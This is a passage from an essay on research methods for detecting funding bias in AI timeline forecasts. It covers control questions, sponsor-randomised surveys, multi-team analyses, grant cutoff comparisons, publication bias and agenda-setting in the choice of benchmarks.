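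Researchers are unlikely to find over 100 separate organisations that forecast AI with developers' money and another 100 that forecast it without. Existing panels are also too small. If 20 of the 339 experts on the monthly panel worked for AI developers, comparing them with the other 319 would have 80% power only for a shift of about two thirds, even if all 339 answered independently. The fixed-question comparison could therefore detect a large funding effect but would probably miss a modest one.

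### Questions in which the funder has no stake

An AI developer's employees may expect every new technology sooner than other people do, regardless of who pays them. Researchers can check for this with control questions in which the funder has no stake, such as when astronomers will confirm a ninth planet or when Japan's population will fall below 100 million. If the funder's interests explain why its forecasters differ from other people on AI questions, the two groups should give similar answers to the control questions.

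Suppose a developer's employees give AI dates 30% sooner than other forecasters do, but also give dates 25% sooner on the control questions. Dividing 0.70 by 0.75 gives 0.93, so their AI dates are only about 7% sooner than we would expect from their answers to the control questions. Most of the original gap would then reflect general optimism.

Researchers need different control questions for each funder. A question about malaria vaccines would be a poor choice for Open Philanthropy, which also funds global health research. Long-range questions about technology make the best controls because optimism about technology would affect those forecasts too, but they are the hardest to find because AI investors often own shares in other new technologies. A question about whether a ninth planet will be discovered is less likely to involve a funder's interests but would reveal less about such optimism.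 Researchers could use several controls of both kinds in any test that compares forecasts.

### Who missed, and in which direction?

Many forecasters answer AI questions that resolve within a year or so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025. The results include these:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
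|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
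| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

The revenue error shows why researchers should compare groups on the same question. Suppose forecasters with money from AI developers had predicted $20 billion and other forecasters $14 billion. Their signed errors would be −$10.4 billion and −$16.4 billion. Both groups are far too low because the growth surprised everyone. Subtracting one error from the other removes that shared surprise:

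(forecast A − outcome) − (forecast B − outcome) = forecast A − forecast B.

The remaining $6 billion is the gap between the groups. Because the outcome cancels out, this gap can't show which group was wrong, so researchers have to look at each group's own errors. In this example the developer-funded group was closer to the outcome, perhaps because its members had seen sales figures.

If a funded group's forecasts err towards the funder's interest on many questions and are less accurate than another group's, that would be evidence of bias. If they lean the same way but are more accurate, better information is the more likely explanation. Similar errors in both groups would be evidence against a difference due to funding, provided there were enough questions to detect one.

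Adding more forecasters can't make up for having few questions, because people who follow the same news tend to make the same mistakes. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which were built by three different companies, on 568 questions with known answers and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging the three models reduces random error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

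The mix of questions matters as well. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall lean towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Two people with equally good judgement would therefore seem biased in opposite directions if one answered only the benchmark questions and the other only the questions on computing power.

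Epoch AI compared two groups on the same benchmark questions, one expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 and the other expecting this later. The first group tended to forecast higher scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39). Researchers could repeat the analysis with groups defined by funding instead of belief. They would need a broader sample, because most participants came through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half expected such machines by 2030.

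More outcomes should be available soon. In April and May 2026, the monthly expert panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, so all three medians may turn out too low. Comparing the groups with each other would remove this kind of shared error.

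### Changing only the sponsor's name

People with different funders also differ in other ways. A survey experiment avoids this problem by asking everyone the same AI questions and randomly assigning which sponsor the introduction names, such as an AI developer, a safety foundation or a government agency. Murrie and colleagues also randomly assigned forensic experts to a side, but in this survey only the sponsor's name would differ, and respondents would see no argument for either side.

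Researchers could vary the named sponsor without lying if three sponsors each paid for a third of the survey and each participant were told who funded her copy. Participants should learn this only after agreeing to take part. Otherwise, people who dislike AI developers might decline a version funded by one, and the groups would no longer be alike. Some may still quit when they see the name, so researchers would have to compare dropout rates. They should also ask participants at the end who paid for the survey, to check that they noticed the name.

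*Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023) provides a precedent from aid research. The researchers, working in Afghanistan, worried that people might exaggerate their needs to get more aid, or their wellbeing to please the project. To measure how far people adjusted their answers to suit the person asking, they randomly gave some people an extra statement just before the questions and others a neutral introduction.

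The experiment needs far fewer people than the fixed-question comparison. If half the staff of each organisation receive each version, anything colleagues have in common affects the answers to both versions equally. Under the assumptions used above, about 210 people per version would be enough to detect a 20% shift, compared with about 1,120 per group when funding differs between organisations. If the versions were not balanced within organisations, 300 people per version would still be enough, provided participants were otherwise independent.

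Surveys of that size are realistic. Grace and colleagues received 1,714 usable answers to their question about machines that can do every task. If that many answers were split between two sponsors, they could reveal a shift of about 11%. In a pilot, Grace and colleagues offered payment to randomly chosen researchers and found that it substantially raised the response rate. They then paid participants $50 each, and at that price 600 people would cost $30,000. Randomising a sponsor's name would take little more work than randomising payment or the wording of a question, both of which they did.

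Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and a few answers that extreme would overwhelm an average of log years. Comparing medians, or asking for the probability of the event by a fixed date, would avoid this.

If the version naming a developer produced shorter timelines, as predicted in advance, and control answers stayed the same, that would be good evidence of anticipation. A difference close to zero with a narrow margin of error would be evidence against an immediate effect of this kind, but it would not rule out anticipation in professional life. An analyst with a three-year grant may need the funder to renew it, whereas Grace and colleagues' survey took about 16 minutes and promised anonymous results.

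Like Murrie and colleagues' experiment, this one can't detect selection, agenda-setting or publication bias. Also, most AI researchers don't forecast for a living. The few dozen people who write influential timeline reports may react differently to a sponsor, but there are too few of them for the experiment to show whether they do.

### Giving many teams one dataset

Choices of data and method can move an AI forecast by years, but a quick survey answer doesn't involve them. To study these choices, researchers could give many teams the same data on AI time horizons and ask each for a doubling time.

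Before any team starts, people with no stake in the result would list every defensible specification. They might combine three starting years, two sets of tasks, three ways to treat cheating and several curves. A computer would then calculate the doubling time under each specification and rank the results. If a team's estimate shows faster growth than 75% of the specifications, the team is at the 75th percentile.

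It is better to compare teams with different funders than to compare each team with the middle of the list. Good analysts might all have sound statistical reasons to avoid the quarter of specifications that give the slowest growth, which would put even an unbiased team above the 50th percentile. If developer-funded teams average the 70th percentile and other teams the 50th, and developers would welcome fast growth, the 20-point gap would suggest a funding effect. The gap should also remain when other experts draw up the list. Nearly equal averages, with a narrow margin of error, would be evidence against a funding effect.

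Differences in training could also produce a gap between teams, because machine-learning engineers and economists learn different ways to fit a trend. To test this, the researchers could give some teams the same numbers labelled as a measure no funder has a stake in. If developer-funded teams still chose specifications that gave faster growth, training would be a better explanation than the funder's interest. Teams that know METR's data well might recognise it despite the label.

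Sample size is also a problem. If teams' percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, detecting a 20-point gap would take about 33 teams per group, and a 10-point gap about 130. Borjas and Breznau had results from 71 teams, but *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* found that their evidence was not robust.

### Before and after a grant

Tracking the same people's forecasts over time can distinguish a funder choosing people who already agree with it from funding changing their views. If a foundation funds people who already expect AI soon, their forecasts will be early both before and after the grant. If the money influences them, their forecasts should move after the grant towards what the foundation would welcome.

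Forecasts also change for reasons other than funding. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. If some of these people had received a grant in between, someone who simply compared their forecasts before and after would have attributed the whole rise to the grant.

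Researchers need to compare the change in grantees' forecasts with the change among similar people who received no grant. Suppose the grantees' median forecast falls from 20 years to 14, while the other group's falls from 20 to 16. The grantees' median is then 70% of its old value and the other group's is 80%. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 gives 0.875, so the grantees' median is 12.5% shorter than if it had followed the other group's trend.

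Existing panels may be too small to test whether funding changes forecasts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found no significant change in forecasts of human-level AI among 49 researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019, but warned that the small sample made changes difficult to test. If half of the 49 had received a grant between the surveys, and the changes in forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.8 in log years, comparing the two halves would have had 80% power only for a shift of about 90% or more.

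Grantees may also have changed their minds before they applied. Someone who has just become convinced that AI is close may apply to a safety foundation for that reason. Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff largely avoids this problem. If a foundation funds applications that score at least 70, the people who scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike, except that only those who scored 71 received money. Researchers could ask all of them the same questions before the decision and again a year later, including any who have given up forecasting by then.

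If successful applicants moved towards the funder's preferred answer and unsuccessful ones did not, that would be strong evidence that money changes conclusions. Equal movement, measured precisely, would suggest that *receiving* a grant makes little difference. But both groups wanted the foundation's money, so both may have adjusted their views or wording while writing their applications. Those who narrowly missed out may also keep trying to please the foundation so that they can apply again. The cutoff comparison would miss both effects. It would also need about 60 people on each side of the cutoff to detect a 50% shift, and the foundation would have to share its scores.

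### Forecasts that never came out

To look for publication bias, researchers would need a list of commissioned forecasts, including unpublished ones. They could ask funders to share their contracts and ask forecasters in confidence about finished forecasts that were never published. For future projects, a public register could record each commission before the work begins, as trial registries do in medicine.

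Suppose a funder commissions 40 forecasts, and 20 of them reach conclusions it welcomes. It publishes 18 of those 20 (90%) and 9 of the other 20 (45%). Readers see 27 forecasts and conclude that two thirds of the evidence supports the funder, when only half does. Such a large difference in publication rates would be evidence of publication bias, while similar rates would be evidence against it.

Some forecasts remain unpublished for harmless reasons, such as the analyst leaving or the result being badly argued or out of date before it was ready. These reasons should affect welcome and unwelcome forecasts about equally, so a difference between their rates of non-publication is more informative than the total number of missing reports. Forecasts that a developer wanted only for internal planning shouldn't count. Researchers could also add the unpublished forecasts to the fixed-question comparison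 and see whether the gap between funders shrinks, as the gap between drug sponsors did in Oostrom's study.

Publication bias can arise without a funder. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* very roughly estimates that public statements date human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and those who don't may never mention it. Record-keeping can add to the bias. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. One dataset had recorded Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. Because published forecasts may lean towards early dates whoever pays for them, a study of missing forecasts would need to compare funders with each other.

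### Measures that nobody builds

Comparing funded and independent estimates of the same quantity cannot detect agenda-setting, in which funders influence which questions are studied. A funder might commission ten forecasts of benchmark scores and none of how many companies profit from AI. Independent forecasters could agree with all ten, but readers would still have no forecast of how many companies profit. A register of commissioned forecasts would not reveal the omission either, because it would list only the forecasts that funders chose to commission.

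Accurate reports could point to opposite conclusions depending on which measures they cover. A report on only the benchmarks that Prieto analysed would suggest that AI was ahead of schedule, and one on only computing power and the number of papers would suggest that it was behind.

To detect this, researchers would have to count the measures themselves. People not paid by the funders under study would first list what a reader needs to know about AI progress, such as performance on tests, reliability at work, use by companies and ability to do original research. For each item, the researchers would record who had paid to measure it, how often new results appeared and how widely the funder had publicised them. They would also record how fast the measure was rising when the funder chose it, because a funder can't know which measures will rise later.

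It would be evidence of agenda-setting if funders who would gain from short timelines mostly built measures on which scores were already rising quickly, and publicised them more when scores rose than when they stalled, while other funders did neither. If the mix of measures and publicity were similar across funders, that would be evidence against a difference between them, though they might all still neglect the same subject.

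Cost is the main confounder, because any funder with a limited budget might choose benchmarks. A computer can mark thousands of coding or mathematics answers cheaply, while judging original research takes experts and measuring AI's use at work requires access to companies. Researchers could control for cost by comparing only measures that cost about the same to build.
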